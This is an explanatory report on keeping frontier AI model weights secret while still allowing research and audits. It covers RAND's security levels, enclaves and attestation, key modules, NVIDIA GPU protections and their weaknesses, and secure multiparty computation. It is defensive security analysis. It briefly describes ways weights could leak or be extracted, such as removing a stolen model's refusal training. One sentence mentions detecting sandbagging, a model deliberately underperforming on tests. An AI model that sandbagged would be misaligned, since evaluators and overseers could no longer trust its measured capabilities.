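# Can Frontier AI Weights Be Locked Away from People and Still Be Studied and Audited?

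## What it means to keep weights from people

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists, layer after layer, by big matrices of weights. Training is the long process of adjusting these weights until the outputs are good. Security researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav told SecurityWeek in 2024 that "weights" is an informal name for all of a model's trainable parameters, and so for everything the model has learned. The weights of a frontier model, one at or beyond the best of its day, fill terabytes.

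Several companies keep the weights of their best models secret, and security specialists have proposed hardware and cryptography that would keep the weights from everyone, including the company's own staff. Other people want to look inside these models. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, outside auditors check a developer's safety claims, and incident investigators try to work out why a model did harm. How much secrecy conflicts with this work depends on what a lock on the weights forbids.

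### Why a copy is as good as the model

Most of this field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and four colleagues, published by the American research organisation RAND. It concentrates on weights because they are the result of all the expensive inputs to a model, including data, algorithmic improvements and computing power. It cites computing costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the finished weights needs only the architecture and enough hardware to run the model. The estimated cost of running it is below half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model handles). The architecture is the plan of how the layers fit together, which an engineer can remember and a thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

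Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Usage monitoring and account bans work only on the developer's servers, and a thief can remove the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. Nobody can recall a copy, either. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights they deliberately publish. Leaks have the same effect, and RAND counted at least one, arguably two, in which the developer permanently lost control of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

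A stolen copy can be useful without being exact. RAND notes that models still perform decently when a thief keeps only four bits of each weight, and many frontier models consist of partly separate "experts", so a quarter of the file might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

The size of weights does help the defender, though, because nobody can memorise a terabyte. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting know-how, contrasts weights, a discrete file that a company can keep in a few guarded places, with research insights, which spread through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. It is therefore at least conceivable that no person has the weights, which is not the case for most trade secrets.

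### Why encryption is not enough

Encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network. But an ordinary processor needs a weight's unencrypted value to multiply by it, so the server decrypts the file when it loads the model and keeps the result in memory for as long as the model serves users. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of that memory, reports that common serving software places the weights in large unbroken regions of the memory of the accelerator (the specialised chip that does the multiplying), leaves them there and reads them in a predictable order, all for speed. A person who can reach the hardware may be able to extract the weights even if all the developer's software is sound.

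The industry's method for keeping weights from people is confidential computing, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, defines as protecting data in use as well as in storage and in transit. It relies on an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a part of a processor or a whole virtual machine whose memory the machine's owner and administrators are not supposed to be able to read. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code and configuration an enclave is running. A remote party can check it before releasing a decryption key to the enclave. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show whether it is harmless, so *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists constrained input and output channels along with attestation and memory encryption among the elements of confidential computing for AI.

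Two other tools recur in proposals for locking weights away. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's secret inputs, so no single machine needs to hold the whole secret.

Attackers of all such schemes look for side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through timing, power use, radio emissions or memory traffic. Many of RAND's experts thought it infeasible to extract a full set of weights through such a small leak. But a 256-bit decryption key is only 32 bytes long and is enough to decrypt the entire file.

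### The people a lockdown is aimed at

The most obvious people to keep weights from are outside thieves, the most capable of whom work for states. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider believes spies now target big technology companies the way they target countries. RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover, and found real-world precedents for the vast majority.

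Cloud and data-centre staff have physical access to the machines. *CloakLM* stresses that a developer that rents capacity does not control the accelerators, the links between them or the neighbouring computers. The developer's contract binds the provider as a company rather than each technician.

The developer's own engineers and executives are harder to exclude, because somebody has to build the model. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A foreign intelligence service can pose as someone else and appeal to an employee's convictions, for example by telling a person who finds the company too secretive that a leak would serve transparency. An attacker who has taken over an honest employee's computer looks much like a malicious insider on the network, and according to Thiergart, researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops in 2025. Among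 the risks involving senior people, RAND lists pressure from investors and "organizationally approved access", where leaders agree, often covertly, to let someone in.

The last group is visiting auditors. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider a leak by evaluators unlikely but possible. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model without its safeguards. They expect technical, legal and physical precautions to contain most of this risk.

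Unlike thieves, engineers and auditors have legitimate reasons to work with the weights, so a lock that simply kept everyone out would defeat part of its purpose.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, industry and AI companies, estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each of the 38 attacks, and used those estimates to work out which defences would be necessary. The team then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

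| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | A measure that bears on who can touch the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access control and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | No direct read access, even for authorised users |
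| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing and hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, or special HSM-like devices |

SL3 adds protection against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at SL2. SL5 concerns the few operations that the strongest states prioritize, and it requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 then impossible to achieve and expected that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A later draft standard turns SL5 into detailed requirements. In December 2026, EconoTimes relayed in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three.

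The scale summarizes expert opinion, and the experts agreed least about its highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

### Reading, running and authorising

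"Access" to weights can mean three different powers, and much of the dispute is about which one is meant. Reading the weights is the power to see the numbers themselves and, in practice, to copy them. Running computations is the power to use the model, for example to ask it questions, record what happens in a middle layer, or train it further on new examples. Authorising is the power to decide who may read or run, and which code may use the weight file. A customer of a commercial chatbot can run the model in one narrow way but cannot read its weights. A researcher whose software loads the weight file can do both, and a security chief who never runs an experiment may control the permissions of everyone who does. The central question is whether a developer can stop everyone from reading the weights and still let people run the computations that research, audits and investigations need.

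RAND's SL3 benchmark is an early attempt to let people run a model without being able to read its weights, and it offers three ways to do this. One is to restrict researchers to functions that the company's security team has certified, such as one that passes an input through the model and returns the final layer's result. Certification is difficult because functions that look harmless can expose the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, a user can call it repeatedly until they have the whole file. An engineer can also extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores outputs during training) the user chooses.

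A second arrangement lets researchers run whatever code they want on a sealed server but limits how much data can leave it. RAND suggests holding total output below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, and mentions a personal quota of a gigabyte a month. At that quota, a lone researcher would need 83 years to smuggle out all of a one-terabyte model. Fifty accounts, the maximum RAND gives as an example, would together need twenty months, or two months if, as RAND advises, one assumes that a tenth of the file's size may be enough. The protection therefore depends on the limit on total output. That limit is also restrictive, since for a one-terabyte model it allows 10 gigabytes a year, less than the 12 gigabytes in a single researcher's quota.

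The remaining option is a room with isolated computers, where engineers can work on the weights freely but can't bring any device in or out. They can still read the weights, but they have no way to take a copy with them.

RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, fit none of these arrangements because they give the user the full weights.

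A person who can single-handedly approve new code for an enclave can undo these protections by approving code that prints the weights. RAND would therefore require two people to approve changes to sensitive code at SL3, and a delay of at least a day at SL4 so that others can object. For SL5, it sketches an HSM-like device whose hardware would permit only inference (ordinary use of the model) and fine-tuning (further training), so that no individual or group could get at the weights. RAND knew of no existing implementation. It intended the device for models in production, and expected training and some interpretability research to stay in an isolated network. People work on the weights directly in that network, so even SL5, the strictest level in 2024, would leave some people in the laboratory able to read them.

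### How deep an outsider can look

Running computations is itself a matter of degree. Charnock and colleagues sort what evaluators can do into three depths.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, which sometimes include its written reasoning. A typical task is to ask hazardous questions of a version of the model without refusal training and score the answers.

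Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and some control over the model. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and can use them to estimate the model's performance more precisely than by repeatedly sampling answers. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning the model on the evaluator's own data to bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts miss.

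With white-box access, an evaluator can view and change all activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input), obtain gradients (which show how a small change in one number would alter the result) and fine-tune the model with any loss function. The evaluator could train a small classifier on the activations to detect sandbagging, which is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted such access on a closed model.

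They define three access levels by combining these depths with the information and time an evaluator receives. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3.

Many writers take white-box access to include the weights themselves. Anyone who holds the weights can do everything on the list, but doing those things doesn't necessarily require holding the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer white-box tools through an interface while keeping the parameters on its servers. They also warn that activations and gradients help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model.

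The three depths do not separate observing a model from altering it, but the two require very different security. Recording activations leaves the model unchanged, but the recordings have to leave the secure system, so the risk is in what gets out. Steering (altering activations while the model runs to shift its behaviour) and fine-tuning (changing the weights) require a way to send changes into the system. They can also leave behind an altered model, perhaps one without its safeguards, that the developer must then guard or delete. RAND's hypothetical SL5 device would allow limited fine-tuning but make no provision for exporting activations, so an auditor could retrain the model inside it but have no way to observe its internal computation.

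## How enclaves and key modules are designed to keep weights from people

In published designs for locking up weights, the model's owner stores the weights only in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only to an enclave running a program the owner approved in advance. Most of the design documents come from companies that sell or use the technology, so they are better evidence of how the parts should fit together than of how well they protect the weights. They also describe fairly openly which people and attacks the hardware cannot stop.

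### Three parties who do not trust each other

The fullest public account is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. It describes three parties involved whenever a model answers a question. The model owner has the weights and the architecture, the data owner sends the questions, and the service provider, usually a cloud company, runs the machines. Each party treats the other two as possible attackers. The paper also assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

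Only the inference program may read the weights, and even the host's operating system kernel may not. The owner must be able to confirm that it authorised the program requesting the weights, and to trace where they go inside that program. The program must use the weights only as inference strictly requires, and it can communicate with the outside world only through one predefined channel.

This arrangement suits a company that wants to run its model on someone else's computers. The paper is less useful to a company that wants to keep weights from its own staff. It says that the owner of a model needing RAND's SL4 or SL5 might want to isolate the weights even from itself, starting with the first training run. The owner could harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted copy is ready, or could train inside an enclave, but the paper doesn't cover how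 to design such an enclave. It also excludes fine-tuning and interpretability research, although it says confidential access might be desirable for both. The paper therefore explains how to protect a finished model while it answers questions, but not how people would build or study one under the same protection.

### From an encrypted file to an answer

Before any enclave runs, the owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays in a key management service, which may keep it in a hardware security module (HSM). The encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary cloud storage. A thief who copies them can't read them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the thief could store the copy until the key leaks or the cryptography fails.

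In the paper's design, the owner writes a policy listing which enclave programs may have the key, and the key service applies it automatically, without anyone approving each launch. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it, by hand if necessary, only when an enclave has to decrypt the weights. The paper doesn't include a quorum rule, but one could require several people to approve connecting the key service or changing the policy. RAND's demand for two approvers of sensitive code rests on the same reasoning.

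The service provider now starts the enclave, usually a confidential virtual machine, through a measured boot. Measuring software means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the software does. The processor measures the firmware, the firmware measures the operating system, and so on up to the program that will run the model. The GPU, the type of accelerator that NVIDIA makes, goes through a similar chain and accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

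Attestation lets someone far away check these measurements. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU combines this key with measurements of its own firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation report. A verifier compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the chip's certificates. The CPU produces a separate signed report on the virtual machine.

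The enclave has generated a fresh public and private key pair and put the public key in its signed report. The key service then verifies the report's signature and checks the measurements against the owner's policy. If everything matches, it uses the master key to decrypt the data key, encrypts the data key again with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the private key, which has never left the enclave, can decrypt this message.

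Commercial systems follow much the same order. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a set-up in which one product from the security company Fortanix handles attestation and policy, and another manages and releases the keys. Fortanix (2025) advertises a joint platform with NVIDIA that includes "HSM-gated key release".

The enclave uses the data key to decrypt the weights in the CPU's memory. The GPU cannot read that memory directly, so NVIDIA's software encrypts the weights again, with a session key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a "bounce buffer", a region of shared memory that the host can read but cannot decrypt without the session key. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). It then computes on the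 decrypted data, encrypts the results and sends them back to the enclave, which passes the answer to the user.

All these checks cover the enclave's state at startup, and attestation typically happens only then, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. An attacker who takes over the program later, for instance through a bug in how it handles users' inputs, is inside an enclave that already has the key.

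### Why a key module cannot guard a running model

A hardware security module (HSM) is a good place for the master key because it never reveals the keys it holds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a well-built key service, a thief needs permission to use the key rather than knowledge of the key itself, and the owner can log, restrict and withdraw that permission.

But an HSM can't run the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and a device built to store keys lacks the memory and computing power for them. If the HSM decrypted the weights itself, it would have to send them unencrypted to a processor that could run the model. So it releases the data key instead, and the enclave decrypts the weights.

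The HSM stops protecting that copy of the weights at this point. A flawed or malicious enclave program could save the data key or send it out, and the HSM cannot take it back. The master key is still safe inside the device, but anyone who has both the data key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights without it. RAND's hypothetical SL5 device avoids this problem only because it would run the inference itself.

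Where the key service runs also decides who has power over it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- The owner can use the cloud company's own key service, which is the most convenient choice. But an attacker who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights, and the cloud company itself essentially has access.
- The owner can run a key service on its own machine. This removes the cloud company's power to edit the policy, but the owner's engineers must then build a secure service and get the checking of attestation reports right.
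- The key service can run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it.

RAND wants SL4 and SL5 systems to generate and store the key inside the enclave. The paper takes this as effectively requiring the last option, in which no separate HSM holds the key. This is awkward in practice because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so engineers would have to keep one running all the time to hold the key in its encrypted memory.

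### Where the weights are in plain form

Even if everything works, the weights exist unencrypted in at least two places, the CPU enclave and the GPU. Unless the owner trained the model inside an enclave, they were also unencrypted on the training servers, and anyone who obtained a forgotten backup from that time could bypass all the later steps. Pattern Labs and Anthropic see no way to avoid decrypting the weights for now. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for models of this size.

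The CPU encrypts whatever the confidential virtual machine writes to the memory chips, so someone who reads those chips directly should find only ciphertext. The GPU protects its memory with access controls instead of encryption. NVIDIA's chip generations also differ in what they encrypt. Hopper, which includes the H100, was the first to offer confidential computing, and Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, came after it.

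| Where the data are | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| In GPU memory inside the chip's package | Plain, behind access controls | Plain, behind access controls |
| Between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Between GPUs in one server | Plain | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |

Gu and colleagues write that code and data must ultimately be unencrypted in GPU memory for the GPU to process them. *CloakLM* states this for both generations and gives speed as the reason, since the GPU rereads the weights for every step of its output. NVIDIA's white paper is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption for everything that enters or leaves the GPU and briefly mention keys for "GPU memories", but they do not describe encrypting the memory inside the GPU package. One Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000, uses external memory chips, and NVIDIA's release notes state that it does encrypt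 its traffic with them.

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs differ in whether they encrypt traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's links between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that this traffic stays unencrypted in the Hopper mode that gives eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. (*CloakLM* describes the links as encrypted on Hopper too, but NVIDIA's documents contradict this.) In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose the traffic. The reply confirmed that it could and called the design an explicit tradeoff between performance and security. It added that instruments able to read the links are probably hard to get, and that connecting one might disturb the signal enough for someone to notice. Blackwell has encryption circuits in the links, which work at close to full speed according to a second thread,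 *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*.

Links between GPUs matter because large models do not fit on one GPU. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least two servers, and the network between them would also need protection. *CloakLM* notes that networks between racks carry both activations and pieces of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave connections between accelerators out of scope. NVIDIA has since extended the protected area. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack in which 72 GPUs of the newer Rubin generation, 36 CPUs and their connections form one secure domain.

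### What researchers found inside NVIDIA's system

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its GPU protection works and keeps most of the firmware and software closed. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the system from patents, drivers NVIDIA has made public, and messages they intercepted on a server with H100s. They could test only one GPU at a time because their server did not support confidential mode on several GPUs at once.

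In one experiment, the researchers acted as a hostile administrator trying to read the GPU's control registers from outside. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of about 4.2 million reads returned zero, so the firewall hides most of what it should. Another 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA does not document what each register is for, so the researchers could not tell whether these values were harmless and asked the company to explain them.

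The researchers also examined six routes by which data pass between the CPU enclave and the GPU. On the main control route, NVIDIA's software encrypted the contents of commands but left the surrounding labels and pointers unencrypted. Someone who controls the host could therefore follow what the GPU is doing, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The duration of some transfers revealed their approximate size. On the route that wipes GPU memory before reuse, the host could see the wiping commands and tamper with the signals that report their completion. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the remaining labels and disguising the timing.

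None of these weaknesses let the researchers obtain the weights. However, they could examine the route that carries the weights less than any other, because it runs through closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on its GPUs. They saw CUDA fetch the keys for encrypted transfers and inferred what it should encrypt, but they marked both the secrecy and the integrity of this route as unknown. The slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". Outsiders therefore still rely largely on NVIDIA's description of how the weights are protected.

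Gu and colleagues also stress that NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on a CPU enclave, a confidential virtual machine based on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. All sensitive code and data pass through this virtual machine on their way to the GPU, and it has full power to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into it has therefore effectively broken the GPU's protection too. Researchers have found a number of flaws in both TDX and SEV.

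The owner of a confidential virtual machine can also overlook a way into it. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a session with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine, even though the hardware shuts out the host beneath it. To prevent this, they attest the running application as well as the virtual machine, release the keys only to the application, and disable the operating system's functions for copying out memory. A valid attestation of the virtual machine alone would not have revealed the problem, so whether an enclave excludes an administrator depends on what the owner chooses to measure.

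### Flaws in the parts and flaws in the assembly

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into two groups. One group, systemic risks, comes from components that any such system must rely on. A CPU or GPU may have a flaw in how it isolates memory, an attacker may have planted malicious functions in a supplier's product before delivery, or someone may break one of the encryption methods. The company running the model cannot redesign the chips, but it can install patches quickly, and RAND recommends that at SL5 it also employ experts to look for unknown flaws.

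Introduced risks come from how a company builds and configures its system. Engineers might leave an enclave in a debugging mode that lets others watch it, or write a key policy that accepts requests from outside the enclave. They might also retire a flawed enclave program without revoking its access to the key. An attacker could then run the old program, which would still pass the policy check, and exploit the known flaw.

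The build process is an especially attractive target, because whoever controls it can put code into the enclave that decrypts the weights. The program that runs may differ from the source code that reviewers read, so reviewing the source is not enough. The paper's preferred solution is a reproducible build, which always turns the same source into exactly the same program, so each party can build it independently and compare the results. The paper also says all parties should be able to audit the source. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less demanding. It says the parties can usually agree on signed files, measurements and a key-release policy, and that only some high-security cases call for source review or an outside audit.

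The same process would apply to any research done in an enclave. The hardware disables debuggers and other tools for watching a program from outside, so researchers who wanted to record activations would have to build the recording into the approved program. Each change to that code would produce a new measurement, which somebody would have to add to the key policy.

### The people who can still reach the weights

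Under NVIDIA's trust model, the platform operator, who runs the physical machines, must not get unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of running memory. The operator can still switch the machines off or refuse to start them. The customer and the application's developers get no unencrypted weights either. The key-release authority is a separate role, which the other parties trust to apply the policy correctly and keep an audit record.

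NVIDIA lists threats that the design does not protect against, including a malicious virtual-machine image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, side channels and physical attack. NVIDIA's white paper, however, excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks and promises protection against basic ones, such as a device inserted into the connection between CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

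Together with the risks in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper, these exclusions leave a fairly long list of people.

| Who | How they might reach the weights |
|---|---|
| Staff who train the model or store the original | They work with the weights before encryption |
| Whoever writes, builds or signs the enclave program | An approved program could send out the weights or the key |
| Whoever administers key release | They could change the policy to favour another program or themselves |
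| Staff of a cloud company that hosts the key service | They might bypass the service's software controls |
| Insiders at NVIDIA, Intel or AMD | They might plant a flaw or vouch for a false enclave |
| Someone with physical access and advanced equipment | They might read memory or side channels directly |

"No human can access the weights" is therefore false as a general description of these systems, and NVIDIA does not quite claim it. In its reference design, NVIDIA promises that the model provider "retains exclusive control of model weights", which leaves the provider's own people in charge. NVIDIA also concludes there that "The model is secure", but names the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform operator as the parties it is secure from. The documents do support a narrower claim, that people who administer the host cannot read the weights by ordinary administrative means while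 a sound, approved program is running. This protection is still valuable because it excludes a large group of technicians and cloud staff, along with any attacker who has only stolen their passwords.

This protection is weaker against insiders at a frontier developer. NVIDIA's table separates the model provider, the author of the enclave software and the key-release authority. The protection is strongest when these are different organisations that check each other. At a developer that serves its own model, all three may be the same company, and in a careless set-up the same few engineers. The developer would have to separate the roles internally, so that nobody who can change the enclave program can also approve its measurement or edit the key policy. It could also give one of the roles to an outside body. Even then, it would still have to trust the chip makers, because every attestation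 depends on keys and certificates that they issue.

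## What secure multiparty computation proves and what it costs

An enclave protects weights only if the chip makers and the people who approve its code are trustworthy. Secure multiparty computation needs no special hardware. Several computers each hold a piece of every weight and run the model together without any of them ever holding a complete weight. Cryptographers can prove that one piece alone reveals nothing about the weight, but the proof applies only if the holders don't pool their pieces. Language models also run at least a thousand times slower this way.

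### Splitting a weight in two

Suppose a model has a weight of 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits are kept. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 15, and gives it to holder A. Holder B gets 92, because 15 + 92 = 107, which ends in 07. Cryptographers call these two numbers shares. A's share is random, so it gives no information about the weight. B's share doesn't either, because 92 would fit any weight, depending on what A holds. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), a system for fine-tuning models on shares, states the general rule that one share is a random number *r* and the other is the secret minus *r*.

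To multiply the weight by 3, an input both holders know, each holder multiplies its own share by 3. A gets 45. B gets 276 and keeps the last two digits, 76. The results add up to 121, which ends in 21, the product of 7 and 3. The holders exchange no messages until they combine their results. They can also add two secrets without communicating, since each holder adds its own shares. A matrix multiplication consists entirely of multiplications and additions, so the holders can multiply a whole matrix of secret weights by known inputs in the same way.

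Real systems use a far larger modulus. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) works modulo 2^64 and reserves 18 bits for fractions.

### Where the holders must communicate

Only the first layer can have inputs that everyone knows. Its output depends on the secret weights, so it has to stay in shares, and the next layer must multiply secret inputs by secret weights. If the holders revealed the output, anyone who knew that the input was 3 and the output was 21 could work out that the weight was 7. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes this problem in a related design, where the client sees all the activations at every non-linear step. A determined client could reconstruct such a model with little effort, one short segment at a time, so the paper does not claim that the weights stay confidential.

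Multiplying two secrets is harder because part of the product combines A's share of one with B's share of the other, and neither holder can compute that part alone. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, a set of three numbers prepared in advance. Suppose that the input 3 is now secret too. Before the computation, the holders receive shares of two random numbers, 12 and 33, and of their product, 396, which becomes 96. They don't learn these numbers. They then reveal two differences to each other, 7 − 12 and 3 − 33, which are 95 and 70 modulo 100. Both look random, because 12 and 33 were random. The product they want is

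96 + 95 × 33 + 70 × 12 + 95 × 70 = 10,721,

which ends in 21. Since 95 and 70 are now public, the holders can compute this sum on their shares using only additions and multiplications by known numbers. Each triple works only once, and each round of multiplications requires an exchange of messages.

The non-linear steps take the most time. These are the exponentials, divisions and comparisons that a transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, performs between matrix multiplications. To compare a shared number with a threshold, the holders need its binary digits, which neither of them has, so they convert their shares in several rounds of messages. PUMA approximates one common function, GELU, by returning zero for inputs below −4, returning the input itself above 3, and using two polynomials in between. Even this simplified version needs three secret comparisons for every value.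 Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, find that non-linear steps take most of the time under multiparty computation, whereas matrix multiplication takes most of it in an ordinary model.

A newer method, function secret sharing, moves much of this communication to an earlier, offline phase. It splits the non-linear function itself into two keys, one for each holder. These keys are large, and the holders need new ones for every inference (Huang, Maeng and Suh, *Beyond Latency*, 2026).

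### What the proof guarantees, and to whom

A security proof specifies how many parties may collude and how they may behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also send false messages or run altered software. PUMA splits each weight into three pieces and gives each of three servers a different pair. Its proof covers one semi-honest server. Any two servers together hold all three pieces, so they can reconstruct every weight.

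Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four protect against malicious ones. *SecP-Tuning* acknowledges that the malicious case is more realistic but uses the semi-honest one because it is much more efficient. For model weights, a semi-honest proof covers a technician who reads one server's memory, but not an intruder who takes over that server and changes its program.

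The proof also doesn't cover what the answer reveals. Dong and colleagues state that PUMA cannot defend against attacks based on the model's results. Das and colleagues note that the architecture, matrix dimensions and prompt length usually remain visible.

Most of this research also aims to hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model, not to hide the weights from that company. Das and colleagues count 49 systems that protect both the prompt and the model, but they use "protecting the model" to mean hiding it from the client. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that in current two-party protocols the server computes with its own unencrypted weights. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. A developer that wanted to keep weights from its own staff would have to distribute shares of them to several servers, as PUMA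 allows, and destroy the original and any backups from training.

### Collusion brings people back in

An engineer who administers two of PUMA's three servers can recover the weights alone. If one developer runs all three, the protection of the weights depends on how it assigns administrator accounts, which is the kind of control it presumably wanted to stop relying on. Huang and colleagues likewise point out that it is hard to guarantee that servers don't collude when they are in one place and controlled by a single cloud provider.

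The developer could give shares to independent organisations, such as a rival company, a university and a government agency. An attacker would then have to break into at least two of them. But the distance between the organisations slows the computation. Huang and colleagues assume that a message and its reply take 70 milliseconds between distant sites and 0.02 milliseconds within a single site, and a protocol with many rounds incurs that delay in each one. They therefore treat the slower network as the realistic case, although many published speeds were measured on fast local networks.

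The fastest two-server systems also rely on a dealer, who prepares the random numbers and keys. In the example above, the dealer knows the number 12. If one of the servers passed on the revealed difference of 95, the dealer could add 12 and 95 to get 107, which gives the weight 7. Ma and colleagues assume such a dealer without specifying who it would be. A real deployment would have to choose a person or organisation for the role and trust them as much as a server.

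Adding parties can raise the number of people who must collude. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports inference with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties, all simulated on 11 servers from one cloud company. Those runs measure the overhead of computing with many parties, not the difficulty of finding 63 independent organisations.

### What it costs to run a language model

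In 2022 the largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters, according to Das and colleagues. PUMA raised this to 7 billion in 2023 with Meta's LLaMA-7B. Its three servers, each with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, took 200 seconds and exchanged 1.8 gigabytes of data to produce the first token from an eight-token prompt. The second token took another 164 seconds. SIGMA, a two-server system, reached 13 billion parameters in 2024, which was still the record when Das and colleagues stopped collecting results in July 2026. They list two larger experiments separately, one with a 16.4-billion-parameter model that activates only about 2.8 billion parameters for each token, and one that ran a 70-billion-parameter model with partial encryption.

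The review gives these figures for one generated token. Das and colleagues projected the figures in the last column from each system's published measurements.

| System and model size | Who computes | Measured time | Data exchanged | Projected time at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 7 billion | Three servers, 20-gigabit network | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee, 7 billion | Two parties, ordinary processors | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours |
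| SIGMA, 13 billion | Two GPU servers and a dealer | 38 seconds | 19 GB | 115 seconds |

SIGMA's time excludes preparation. Each token uses up 419 gigabytes of keys, which would take about six minutes to deliver over a 9.4-gigabit network. FuseFSS, from 2026, improves on SIGMA by a factor of 1.24 to 1.5 on smaller models and shrinks the keys by 20 to 24 percent. Still, an unprotected 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds, and Das and colleagues put the remaining gap at three to five orders of magnitude.

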